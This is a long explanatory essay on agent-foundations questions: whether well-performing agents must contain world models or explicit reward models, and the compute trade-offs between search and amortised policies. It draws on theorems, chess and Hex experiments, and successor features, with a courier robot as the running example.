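The limit on program length can't be too strict, because no very short program performs well in many environments, so Altair requires it to leave room for at least one real agent. He then imagines letting the policies run for longer, demanding better performance and lowering the permitted length. Ideally, a theorem would take a machine-learning model's number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it did, and give the minimum amount of agent structure it must have. On this scale, a lookup table might score 0 and an ideal agent 1.

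Nobody has proved such a theorem. Altair says the idea is not yet a conjecture, because most of its terms, including "structure", are still undefined. He would be equally excited by a disproof, and he accepts that a class of policies might reach perfect performance in the limit without any agent structure.

The length limit rules out the table, but it doesn't prove that a capable agent needs a reward model. The policy-only courier's neural network is also vastly shorter than the table, and the left-wall rule is shorter still. A good policy with a short description must exploit some regularity in its environments, but that doesn't imply that it does so by scoring outcomes.

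Unless a table works well by luck, it seems that something must have evaluated outcomes to fill it in. But that evaluation happened in the agent's history, not in the finished agent.

### What has been proved about world models

Researchers do have theorems for one of Altair's three parts, the world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that receives a goal along with its observations and returns an action. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the lift, then the third floor, then room 12, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current state completely and can get from any state to any other.

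The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ is a kind of regret. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability *P*, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

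Suppose a transition happens half the time. For an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of depth 101, the error in the estimate of that probability is at most 0.075. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), but on goals of depth 1,001, the limit is about the same, at 0.071. So even a rather unreliable agent must have learned a lot about its environment if it has some success with very long tasks.

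Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even when such an agent is perfect, its policy is not always enough to recover the transition probabilities to any useful accuracy.

In the title, "contain" means that the policy carries enough information for somebody to reconstruct the transition probabilities by giving the agent enough goals and watching what it does. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that a model of cause and effect can be recovered from an agent's choices. Levine points out that this earlier theorem leaves open how the agent represents the model internally, and whether it represents it at all.

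*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by allowing the agent to act at random and to see only part of the state. δ must be below one half, because otherwise an agent that answered every either-or question by tossing a coin could qualify without revealing anything.

Cifuentes finds the result on partial observation counterintuitive, since it covers worlds in which every state looks the same. He explains that in his test goals only the first action requires knowledge. After that, wandering at random is optimal, because the agent is not penalised for taking a long time. The goals also refer to hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in a completely unobservable world would not need to know how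 that world works. Adding a time penalty might also make the theorem false. The result is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary tasks than the paper's title suggests, because those tasks usually have deadlines and visible results.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that if an agent is competent across a distribution of tasks, its policy encodes a model of part of the environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent falls short on some reachable goals, one can construct a false model of the environment under which its policy meets the required standard. An observer who had only the policy could not tell that the model was wrong.

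### Nayebi's betting goals

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over a family of tasks. His proof turns knowledge about the world into bets.

Suppose the courier stands at a lift, and each press of the call button opens the doors with some probability *P*. Before pressing, it must predict how many of its next *n* presses will open the doors, choosing "left" for at most *k* or "right" for more than *k*. It then makes the *n* presses and achieves the goal if its prediction is correct. There is one such goal for each *k* from 0 to *n*.

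If *P* is 0.7 and *n* is 10, the best bet is "more than *k*" for every *k* from 0 to 6, and "at most *k*" from 7 upwards. A perfect courier therefore chooses "right" seven times. Nayebi's estimate subtracts one half from that count and divides by *n*, which gives 0.65. The estimate gets closer to 0.7 with more attempts, and calculating it doesn't require opening the robot or watching the lift.

Real agents sometimes make the wrong bet. Nayebi defines regret as 1 − *V*/*V*\*, where *V* is the agent's chance of success and *V*\* is the best possible chance. If a bet wins with probability 0.75 on one side and 0.25 on the other, its margin, the distance from an even chance, is 0.25. An agent that picks the worse side 3 percent of the time succeeds with probability 0.97 × 0.75 + 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.735, so its regret is 1 − 0.735/0.75 = 0.02. In general, for a bet with margin *m*, the regret is the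 frequency of wrong choices multiplied by 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*). An agent with low regret can therefore only rarely pick the wrong side when the margin is large, but it can do so often when the margin is close to zero, because those mistakes add very little to its regret.

The theorem adds this up over all states, actions and thresholds. If the average regret is at most *d*, the average error in the reconstructed transition probabilities is at most

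*t*/√*n* + *d*/*c* + O(1/*n*),

where O(1/*n*) stands for a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The constants depend on the margin γ above which one counts a bet as clear, with *c* = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and *t* = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

With γ = 0.25, *c* is 2/3 and *t* is √3, or about 1.73. For *n* = 400 attempts and an average regret of 0.02, the first term is 1.73/20, or about 0.087, and the second is 0.02/(2/3) = 0.03. Ignoring the O(1/*n*) term, the average error is at most about 0.12. With 10,000 attempts and the same regret, the bound falls to about 0.05. It can't fall below 0.03 however large *n* becomes, because the second term comes from the agent's mistakes. With a single attempt, the first term is above 1, which doesn't constrain a probability, so Nayebi's bound doesn't constrain short-sighted agents either.

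A similar argument applies to memory. Suppose the third and fourth floors look identical from the lift, and a certain bet wins with probability 0.75 on one floor and 0.25 on the other. A courier that doesn't remember which floor it is on must bet the same way on both, so its regret averaged over the two floors is one third, whichever way it bets. An agent with lower average regret on such pairs must remember something that distinguishes the two floors.

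Nayebi then considers environments that change between regimes. Suppose the lifts stop working during a fire drill, and nothing near the lift shows that there is a drill. The right answer to "will the doors open?" then differs from the answer on an ordinary day. If an agent has low regret on both kinds of day, its memory must register which regime the agent is in whenever that changes the right bet. Nayebi compares persistent variables of this kind to the moods and bodily drives that influence an animal's behaviour in many tasks at once. He calls the variables "functional primitives of emotion", but does not claim that the agent feels anything.

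In the formal statement of this result, the regime affects only which prediction is correct. The result is therefore not a theorem about values, though it may look like one because hunger and fear affect what an animal wants. A courier can remember the fire drill without having any view about whether drills are bad. Nayebi describes necessity as "task-relative", and no theorem of this type can show that an agent must keep a distinction that its tasks never test.

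Another of Nayebi's corollaries covers tests that fall into blocks, such as some about lifts and others about people. The agent's memory has to preserve the important distinctions within every block, which Nayebi calls "informational modularity". A single memory that mixes the blocks together can satisfy this, so the corollary doesn't establish that an engineer could remove or replace the memory for one block.

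### The goal comes from outside

In the theorems of Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes, and Nayebi, the agent receives its goal as an input. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning produces a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their own theorem recovers the world model from a policy and a goal. An agent that satisfies the theorem's conditions must respond differently to different goals, so it has to process the goal it receives. But the theorem doesn't establish that the agent does this by scoring outcomes, or that it has any goal when nobody supplies one.

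In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) study an agent with one fixed goal and no goal input. They treat all possible environments with *n* states and *m* actions as equally likely, and prove that learning which policy is optimal provides *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment. For a building with 100 squares and four possible moves, that is 200 bits. The figure is the same for any reward function that isn't constant, but extracting the information requires knowing the reward function. The theorem measures what the policy reveals about the environment, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form the agent's knowledge takes.

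In a sense, von Neumann and Morgenstern already showed how to use bets to recover values instead of beliefs. Nayebi uses bets with known payoffs to find out which probabilities the agent acts on, while the observer who assigned 0.7 to room 8 used lotteries with known probabilities to find out how the robot ranked the rooms. If "contains" means only "is determined by the agent's behaviour", then an agent with consistent preferences contains a utility function just as a competent agent contains a world model. This is at most a claim about an implicit reward model.

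The closest result from 2026 concerns value functions. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, study agents that learn values for many different goals and have no explicit world model. The Bellman equation links the value of a move to what happens next:

value of a move = expected reward + discounted value of the next state.

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually treat the environment as fixed and adjust the values until the equation holds. Letcher and colleagues keep the values and rewards fixed and adjust a model of the environment instead, a procedure they call P-learning.

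One goal may not be enough to recover the model. In a maze with a single reward at the exit, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit, so you can't tell from the values which of two equally distant squares a move leads to. More goals remove the ambiguity. In a simple simulated building with four rooms, one goal was enough for almost perfect recovery when moves always worked, four when wind sometimes pushed the agent, and 20 when it could be teleported. Letcher and colleagues also trained an agent, with only four goals, to move a simulated arm to target positions. They extracted its implicit world model and trained new policies entirely inside it. These policies were close to optimal at reaching target speeds, which the original agent had never practised.

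Letcher and colleagues also infer the world model, using the agent's value function and rewards they already know. They assume the agent has a value function and don't prove that a capable agent must have one.

The same equation gives the reward if one has the values and the floor plan. The value-table courier lists 7 for going east from its starting square, and its best entry on the next square is 8. Subtracting 8 from 7 gives −1, the penalty for a move. An agent with an accurate value table therefore has an implicit reward function that anyone with the floor plan can work out. But without the floor plan, the table fits any building if one changes the rewards to match. This is one form of the trade-off between beliefs and values that the researcher Jessica Taylor has discussed as a duality.

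As of October 2026, there appears to be no theorem showing that an agent that performs well must store a scoring of outcomes.

### One behaviour, many rewards

A more basic obstacle to such a theorem is that behaviour doesn't single out a reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines suitable rewards. They argued that a reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy does.

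This is hard to prove because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, because every policy is then optimal. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which tests whether the beliefs that language models report explain their actions, has to exclude functions that assign 1 to whatever the agent does, because such a function would fit even a bottle cap.

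Assuming more about how the agent chooses can reduce the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers agents that take better moves more often, according to a fixed formula, in an environment whose workings the observer knows. The zero reward no longer fits, since an agent with that reward would move at random. But Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that an observer can still identify the reward function only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state. The reward functions that fit can differ by the potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves, with any discounting applied.

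If the potential in the courier's corridor is 0 on the starting square, 2 on the next, 4 on the one after that and 0 in room 12, the moves east earn 1, 1 and 5 instead of −1, −1 and 9. The total is still 7, and any other trip from the starting square to room 12 also keeps its old total. An observer in the corridor therefore can't tell whether the robot values only arriving or also enjoys every step east.

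The difference can matter when the building changes. If somebody puts a wall across the corridor and the rewards stay attached to the same squares and moves, the robot with the original rewards loses a point each time it pushes against the wall, so it has reason to look for a way round. The other robot gains a point for each push and could stay there forever. Observations from several environments can therefore help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough, a reward function learned from them will transfer to new ones, even though it isn't fully identified.

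An observer who doesn't know the environment may learn nothing about an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Harwood and colleagues prove that, for any non-constant reward function, each possible policy is the best one in an equal share of environments. An observer who considers all environments equally likely, and learns only the policy, therefore has no more reason to attribute one of these reward functions to the agent than another.

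Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent plans well. They treat a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. To explain an agent's behaviour, one needs a planner and a reward function that together give the policy one has observed. Some pairs that fit are degenerate:

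- A perfectly rational planner, with a reward of 1 for each action the agent in fact takes.
- A planner that ignores its reward function and always returns this policy, with a reward of zero.
- A planner that always picks the worst action, with a reward of −1 for each action the agent takes.

On the last of these, the courier hates everything it does and is perfectly incompetent at avoiding it.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't reliably give the correct explanation, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs consist of the policy plus a few fixed lines of code, so they are almost as simple as possible. The explanation people would consider correct may well be longer. Suppose the courier always stops for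 ten minutes at a window. It may like the view, or it may have a fault in its navigation. The correct explanation has to specify which is true, and the policy doesn't contain that information.

It can still be useful to test whether a short scoring rule predicts what an agent does in new buildings. If an observer assumes that the courier is competent, its reliable arrival at room 12 is good evidence about what it pursues. But that inference depends partly on the assumption of competence, which the behaviour alone doesn't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann also don't show that agents lack reward models. An engineer could still inspect the planning courier's internals and read its score.

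A theorem whose only premise is that an agent performs well can't show that the agent has an explicit reward model, because a machine without one, such as a lookup table, can have the same policy. The theorem would need a further premise about the machine, such as a limit on its size or computing time, or a fact about how it was trained.

The answer could depend on whether the proof assumes a limit on the agent's program length or on its computing time. A short chess program can contain the rules, a search through every possible continuation and a score for checkmate. It would play perfectly, but no computer could finish the search. A neural network that picks a good move immediately needs a far longer description. A limit on length therefore tends to favour a machine that explicitly scores outcomes, while a limit on computing time may favour one that doesn't.

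## What does it cost to keep the goal separate?

An agent that keeps its goal in a separate scoring rule still has to use that rule to choose actions, usually by searching. In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), Millidge argues that the computation this search requires is the reason engineers so often build agents whose goals they can't swap. His argument is about runtime orthogonality, so it could be correct without refuting the orthogonality thesis.

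The argument starts with planning. A factored agent has to search again at every decision, which takes a great deal of computation. The scoring rule itself adds almost none, since the planning courier's rule fits on one line.

Engineers do most of this computation in advance by training a policy or a value function. The result takes little compute to use, but a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another. Millidge considers this a good trade if the agent will only do one task or a few similar ones.

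Training can also narrow what the agent knows about the world. When reward is the only training signal, the network may learn only what helps it obtain that reward. A courier that has only delivered to room 12 may have no record of where the power sockets are. If its owner later wants it to find one, a new scoring rule won't supply that information.

Millidge concludes that the fully factored agent is one end of a range of designs that trade flexibility against efficiency. He doesn't estimate how much efficiency is lost to flexibility at high levels of capability, but he expects many specialised systems if the loss is very large and perhaps a single general one if it is small.

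### Deciding now or in advance

An earlier post by Millidge, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, names the two ways of choosing. A direct optimiser works out an answer when a situation arises, as the planning courier does. An amortised optimiser learns a mapping from situations to answers during training, then applies it, so each later decision takes little computation.

Direct and amortised optimisers would differ even with unlimited computing power. A direct optimiser would find the best solution. An amortised one would learn the best guess its training examples support, so if none of them contains a good solution, extra computation only makes it match the examples more closely. It also has to generalise from those examples to handle new situations. In chess, it would have to learn from millions of games, while a search program needs none.

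Direct planning works poorly when there are many possible actions, when outcomes depend on chance, or when information is hidden. These conditions are common outside board games.

Most successful planners therefore combine the two. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, one network suggests which moves to examine and another estimates who is winning, so the search doesn't have to continue to the end of the game. Millidge thinks advanced AI will probably be a hybrid that relies mostly on amortisation, though he says he is highly uncertain.

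In a hybrid of this kind, the goal is no longer fully separate. Suppose an engineer wanted AlphaGo to lose as quickly as possible. The engineer could quickly change the score at the end of the game and leave the search procedure as it was. But both networks learned from games that the players were trying to win, so the engineer would have to retrain them.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose the courier robot has four possible moves at each step and looks ten steps ahead. Its search tree has 4 nodes after one move, 16 after two, and so on up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 after ten, for a total of 1,398,100. If examining a node takes one unit of computation, each decision takes 1,398,100 units.

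Suppose also that training a policy for room 12 costs 10⁹ units, and that each decision with the trained policy costs 100. (These figures are only illustrations.) The policy saves 1,398,000 units per decision, so the training pays for itself after about 715 decisions. In general, the break-even point is

*n* = *T* / (*C* − *c*),

where *T* is the cost of training, *C* is the cost of a decision by search, and *c* is the cost of a decision with the trained policy.

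If every goal needs its own policy, the count starts again with each goal. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips of ten moves each. The planner uses about 14 billion units on them, wherever they lead. If every trip goes to room 12, a trained policy does the same work with about 1 billion. If every trip goes to a different room, the engineers have to train 1,000 policies, which takes a trillion units, about 70 times what the planner uses. The number of decisions is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how often the robot uses each goal.

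The result also depends on how far ahead the robot has to look. Each extra step roughly quadruples the computation needed for a search. At 15 steps, one decision takes about 1.4 billion units, more than the entire training run, assuming training doesn't also need more computation. But a planner doesn't have to search before every move. In a building with no surprises, it can search once and follow the plan for all ten moves. Training then saves computation overall only after about 716 trips.

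Tree search is a wasteful way to plan in a small building because many of the million or so ten-move sequences end on the same square, and the search examines each of them separately. Dynamic programming avoids this repetition by listing the states and working backwards. It finds the best move from every square when one move is left, uses those results to find the best move when two are left, and continues up to ten. With 100 squares and four moves, that takes 10 × 100 × 4 = 4,000 calculations. The robot then has the best move for every square it could reach on the trip, and a new destination requires another 4,000 calculations. Keeping the goal separate therefore takes so little computation that there is no reason to use a billion units on training.

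This only works if the planner can list the states. Suppose the state also includes the battery charge, in 100 levels, and whether each of 20 doors is open. The 100 squares become about 10 billion states, and ten rounds of dynamic programming take about 400 billion calculations, far more than the tree search needs. Chess programmers have solved endings with a few pieces by working backwards, but the full game has far too many positions for this method.

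Other methods fall between a full search and a new policy for each goal. Successor features, for example, let an agent reuse one set of predictions for many rewards.

### What search adds in board games

Some of the clearest measurements come from board games, where researchers can have the same trained network play with and without search. They usually report Elo ratings, in which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Ratings from different studies aren't comparable because they depend on the opponents.

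DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned Go from 29 million games against itself. With search and five seconds per move, it had a rating of 5,185. Without search, the network played the move to which it assigned the highest probability, and the rating fell to 3,055. That was still almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, a 2015 program that used search and beat the European champion. The network owed much of that strength to earlier searches, because DeepMind had trained it to predict the moves that search selected.

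Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search more training can replace in the board game Hex. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes, saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages, and varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes on a 9 × 9 board. For the same playing strength, ten times as much computation in training reduced the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, until the search had shrunk to a single node.

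We can put this ratio into the break-even calculation. Suppose a Hex program uses 10¹⁵ operations in training and 10⁹ for each move. An equally strong program could use 10¹⁶ in training and about 6.7 × 10⁷ for each move. After about 9.6 million moves, the second program would have used less computation in total. Jones had expected to need much less computation during play than in training, and explains that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

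The best of these networks can play Hex perfectly on a small board, but chess is harder. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a chess program's search a network could replace. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take about 8,864 days to run one at a time. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the best, without looking further ahead.

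In a tournament between programs, the network's rating was 2,299, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied the evaluations reached 2,711. Ruoss and colleagues also tested two programs that had learned by playing themselves. Each has a policy network, which suggests moves, and a value network, which estimates who will win:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Both networks with search |
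|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

For both programs, search added more than 400 points to the better of the two networks.

The 270-million-parameter network still scores moves, so it resembles the courier with the value table more than the policy-only courier. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to name Stockfish's best move directly. These solved 65.7 percent of a set of puzzles, while small networks that scored moves solved 83.3 percent. This difference is weak evidence that capable play needs scoring, because the full data set held about 29 times as many examples for the networks that scored moves. Each position provides an evaluation for every legal move but only one best move. Ruoss and colleagues suspected that the extra data explained most of the difference, and a comparison with equal amounts of data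 largely confirmed this.

The large network also had trouble finishing games it was clearly winning. It gave many moves a winning chance of nearly 100 percent and switched from one plan to another. In games against people and other programs, the researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five seemed certain to win. So the network had a little help from search in reaching its rating of 2,895 against people online, which is in the grandmaster range.

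The network's skill also depends on familiar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that it drops to nearly amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. The aim and the moves are the same as in ordinary chess, apart from some details of castling. A search program can apply the rules directly to these positions, while the network has to generalise from ordinary games.

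More recent networks are better, but search still helps them. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested the same frozen network against the same opponent with different amounts of search. Increasing the search from 200 to 1,600 visits to positions in the tree raised the program's share of the points from 0.318 to 0.748, a gain of about 320 Elo points. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a new type of network that added more than 100 points to Leela Chess Zero and helped it beat Stockfish in major tournaments. Leela still searches when it plays, as does Stockfish, which led Leela by 3,652 to 3,444 on one rating list in April 2026 (*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, 2026).

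Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think that part of the gap comes from how these networks learn. The network they studied had learned to predict how often a search visits each move, which is only a rough guide to the move that works best without search. Its training games also came from a stronger player that used search, so they contained different positions from those the network reaches by itself. The researchers had the network play against itself without search and trained it further on the results. The share of test puzzles it solved rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved more at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points in games.

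Miłosz and colleagues are also cautious about calling such networks grandmasters. The evidence from games against people comes almost entirely from fast online play, and nobody has tested these networks at the slower pace of serious tournaments.

A choosing agent can also be partly direct and partly amortised on the inside. Earlier researchers found evidence that Leela's network represents good future moves even when no search program is running. An agent without an explicit planner may therefore do some planning within a single pass through its network.

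Developers of language models face a similar choice between training and use. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes both in a single compute budget. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of training text, training uses 6*ND* of the budget and sampling *k* answers uses 2*Nk*. If developers plan to sample many answers, the best use of the budget is a smaller model trained on much more text than usual. This calculation counts a problem as solved if any of the *k* answers is correct, so it leaves out the compute needed to identify the correct answer.

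In all the chess, Go and Hex experiments, the players had one fixed goal, which was to win. The experiments therefore measure how much training it takes to replace search when the goal never changes. They support Millidge's claim that amortisation saves computation during play, but they don't measure how much more training or computation a new goal would require. They also show that the strongest programs still use search, even though a fixed goal makes search easier to amortise.

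### How expensive is generality?

Millidge describes the high cost of generality as "a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem". Several theorems have that name. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known ones for search in 1997, showing that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

Three closed drawers illustrate why. Each drawer either contains a parcel or doesn't, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. You learn nothing about the third drawer by opening the other two, so no order of opening them is better than any other. A real office is more predictable, because people tend to leave parcels in the drawer marked "parcels". A robot that looks there first will usually do better, whoever the parcel is for.

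The theorems give equal weight to every possible problem, and most of those have no pattern to exploit. We therefore can't use them to work out how much a method loses by being general in a world with a lot of structure. They also count the possibilities a method tries but ignore the computing time it needs to choose them, which is what makes the courier's planning demanding. Millidge's argument doesn't really need the theorems. He also writes that the trade-off depends on the natural structure of the solutions, which researchers have to measure.

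One reason to expect less overhead is that different goals need much of the same knowledge. The courier can use one floor plan to reach any room. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) makes this case for world models in general. An agent without a world model has to learn its policy from scratch whenever the reward changes, whereas a world model separates knowledge of the environment from any particular task.

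Suppose a courier policy takes a billion units of training, with 900 million used to learn how the building works and 100 million to learn to reach a particular room. Training 50 robots from scratch, each for a different room, takes 50 billion units. Sharing a world model reduces the total to 900 million plus 50 × 100 million, or 5.9 billion.

An agent that can do a wide range of tasks has to know most of this anyway. For example, it needs to know about sockets because some of its tasks involve them. Keeping the goal separate therefore requires little extra knowledge. One reader of *Orthogonality is expensive* made the related suggestion that foundation models (large networks trained on very broad data) can pursue more or less any goal a person might plausibly have, because such goals are plausible under the training data.

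But shared knowledge reduces the computation needed to train new policies, not the computation needed for search, which strengthens the case for amortisation. If training for a new room takes only 100 million units, it saves computation overall after about 72 decisions instead of 715. An efficient agent might therefore keep its goal separate while it learns, and then compile each frequently used goal into a policy. Dreamer 4, which uses its reward head only in training, has roughly this design.

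### What a world model can leave out

Whether an agent has a broad world model to share depends on how it learned the model. An agent with a single goal can plan well with a model that is wrong about many things. Christopher Grimm and colleagues formalized this idea in 2020 as value equivalence. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if it correctly computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation (expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state) for every policy and value function in a chosen set. It can be wrong about anything that doesn't change the result.

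Suppose a swing door leads the courier robot to room 5 with probability 0.9 and to room 6 with probability 0.1, but the robot's model has these probabilities swapped. If the robot is going to room 12, which is equally far from both rooms, each room has a value of 8, so the model predicts the correct expected value of 8 despite the error. Now suppose the robot has to deliver to room 5 instead, so that reaching room 5 is worth 10 and reaching room 6 is worth 7. The true expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7, but the same error makes the model predict 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3.

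This supports Millidge's claim that a world model learned for one reward can lack information needed for other goals. But value equivalence is always relative to a set of value functions, and a larger set allows fewer errors in the model. A model that has to give correct values for trips to both room 12 and room 5 can't mix up the two probabilities.

*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, July 2026) reports experiments on what such models learn. In one experiment, a model similar to DreamerV3 received images that depended on four slowly changing quantities and also contained a large distracting pattern. Vakalis then tested how well a linear readout could recover the four quantities from part of the model's internal state. The measure was *R*², which is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0 if the readout does no better than guessing the average.

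*R*² for the four quantities together was only 0.10 when the model had to predict a value that depended on one combination of them, and 0.765 when it had to predict all four. Those two set-ups also differed in other ways, so Vakalis increased the number of independent predictions from one to four while keeping the rest of the design the same. Each time, the model learned as many independent combinations as it had independent predictions to make. Giving more weight to a single prediction didn't make it learn more combinations.

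The result was different in another environment, where all four quantities were plainly visible in every observation. A model that only learned to reconstruct its observations captured all four, and so did one that also learned a single reward. An agent trained with the single reward earned at least 90 percent as much as one whose training covered the full set of values. A reward-trained model can therefore keep information that its reward doesn't require, if another part of its training teaches it that information.

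But a model that learns to predict observations may not learn every hidden quantity that affects them. In a further experiment, a hidden number affected how one part of the observations changed over time, somewhat as friction affects a moving object. Learning this number would have reduced the total training loss by only about 0.3 percent, and Vakalis couldn't recover it from any of the five models trained only to predict observations. A model with the same design and data did learn it when also trained to predict it directly, although one of the two runs needed a heavier weight on this extra task.

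These are small, artificial environments, and Vakalis points out that information may be present even if a simple readout fails to find it. A companion paper, *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (Vakalis, 2026), adds that a model can predict reward and value well and still make errors that matter for planning but that the usual tests don't measure. Good performance on deliveries to room 12 therefore gives the courier's owner only weak evidence that the robot's world model would support a different goal. The owner would be safer testing the model's predictions about sockets before relying on it to find one.

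## Can an agent switch goals without planning from scratch?

When the destination changes, the courier with the value table has to be retrained, and the planning courier has to search again. Researchers have also built agents that can switch to a new goal almost immediately, without searching or retraining.

### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of a few measurable features of that step:

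*r* = *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + …

For the courier, φ₁ could be the number of parcels it delivers in the step and φ₂ the energy it uses. The weights *w* express the goal. The agent learns how much of each feature it can expect in total after an action, with later amounts discounted. These totals are the successor features, written ψ, and they give the value of an action in state *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *w*₁ψ₁(*s*, *a*) + *w*₂ψ₂(*s*, *a*) + …

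Suppose the courier has learned that action A leads to 3 parcels delivered and 5 units of energy used, and action B to 2 parcels and 1 unit. With weights (1, 0), only parcels count, so A is worth 3, B is worth 2, and the courier chooses A. When the battery runs low, the owner changes the weights to (1, −0.5). A is now worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and B is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the courier chooses B. Switching goals took a few multiplications. Barreto and colleagues compare the weights to an animal's hunger and thirst, which change how much it wants food or water without changing where the food and water are.

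However, each total only holds for a particular policy. Perhaps A uses 5 units because the robot's learned policy goes on to climb the stairs for a third parcel. If the robot took A and turned back before the stairs, it might deliver 2 parcels using half a unit, which is worth 1.75 under the new weights. That is better than B, but the robot has no stored total for that policy.

Storing totals for several policies helps. The agent scores each action under every stored policy, keeps the highest score for each action, and takes the action that comes out best. Barreto and colleagues prove that this does at least as well as any of the stored policies, apart from errors in the estimates. It can do better than all of them, because the agent chooses again at every step and can begin with one policy and finish with another. They also limit how much reward the agent loses compared with the best possible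 policy for the new goal:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance + ε).

Here γ is the discount factor, φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector, ε is the error in the estimated values, and the distance is between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has learned a policy. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1 and no estimation error, a courier trained for (1, 0) and switched to (1, −0.5) could lose up to 10. This guarantees little, because no policy could earn more than about 11. For a switch to (1, −0.05), the limit is 1. The guarantee is therefore useful mostly for goals close to ones the agent has practised.

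The agent is also limited to goals that a weighted sum of its chosen features can express. No setting of the two weights can reward the courier for being quiet, because neither feature measures noise. The choice of features can matter even for simple destinations. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, point out that if the features are a robot's two map coordinates, a weighted sum always increases towards one side or corner of the map, so it can't single out a room in the middle. But if twelve offices form a ring, two features (the sine and cosine of each office's angle) are enough to send the robot to any of them, because each office scores highest under some pair of weights.

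In one of Barreto and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected objects in four rooms while the values of three kinds of object changed 250 times. It earned over twice as much reward on average as another method that also reused old policies. The agent kept learning after each change, so this is better evidence of faster relearning than of instant switching. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach four targets also got better at reaching eight others. Its features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the designers had built the test goals into them. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also found that old successor features significantly speed up learning on a new task, but concluded that a properly transferable representation must not depend on the best policy for the old task.

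### Forward-backward representations

In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) set out to handle any reward after a single training phase, without anyone choosing features. They start from *M*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the expected number of later visits to state *s′*, discounted as before, if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows a fixed policy. The value of the action is the sum of *M*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × *r*(*s′*) over all states *s′*.

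Suppose going east gives the courier 0.8 discounted visits to room 12 and 0.3 to a wet patch of floor. If room 12 is worth 10 and the wet patch −2, going east is worth 8 − 0.6 = 7.4. A new reward changes the 10 and the −2 but not the visits.

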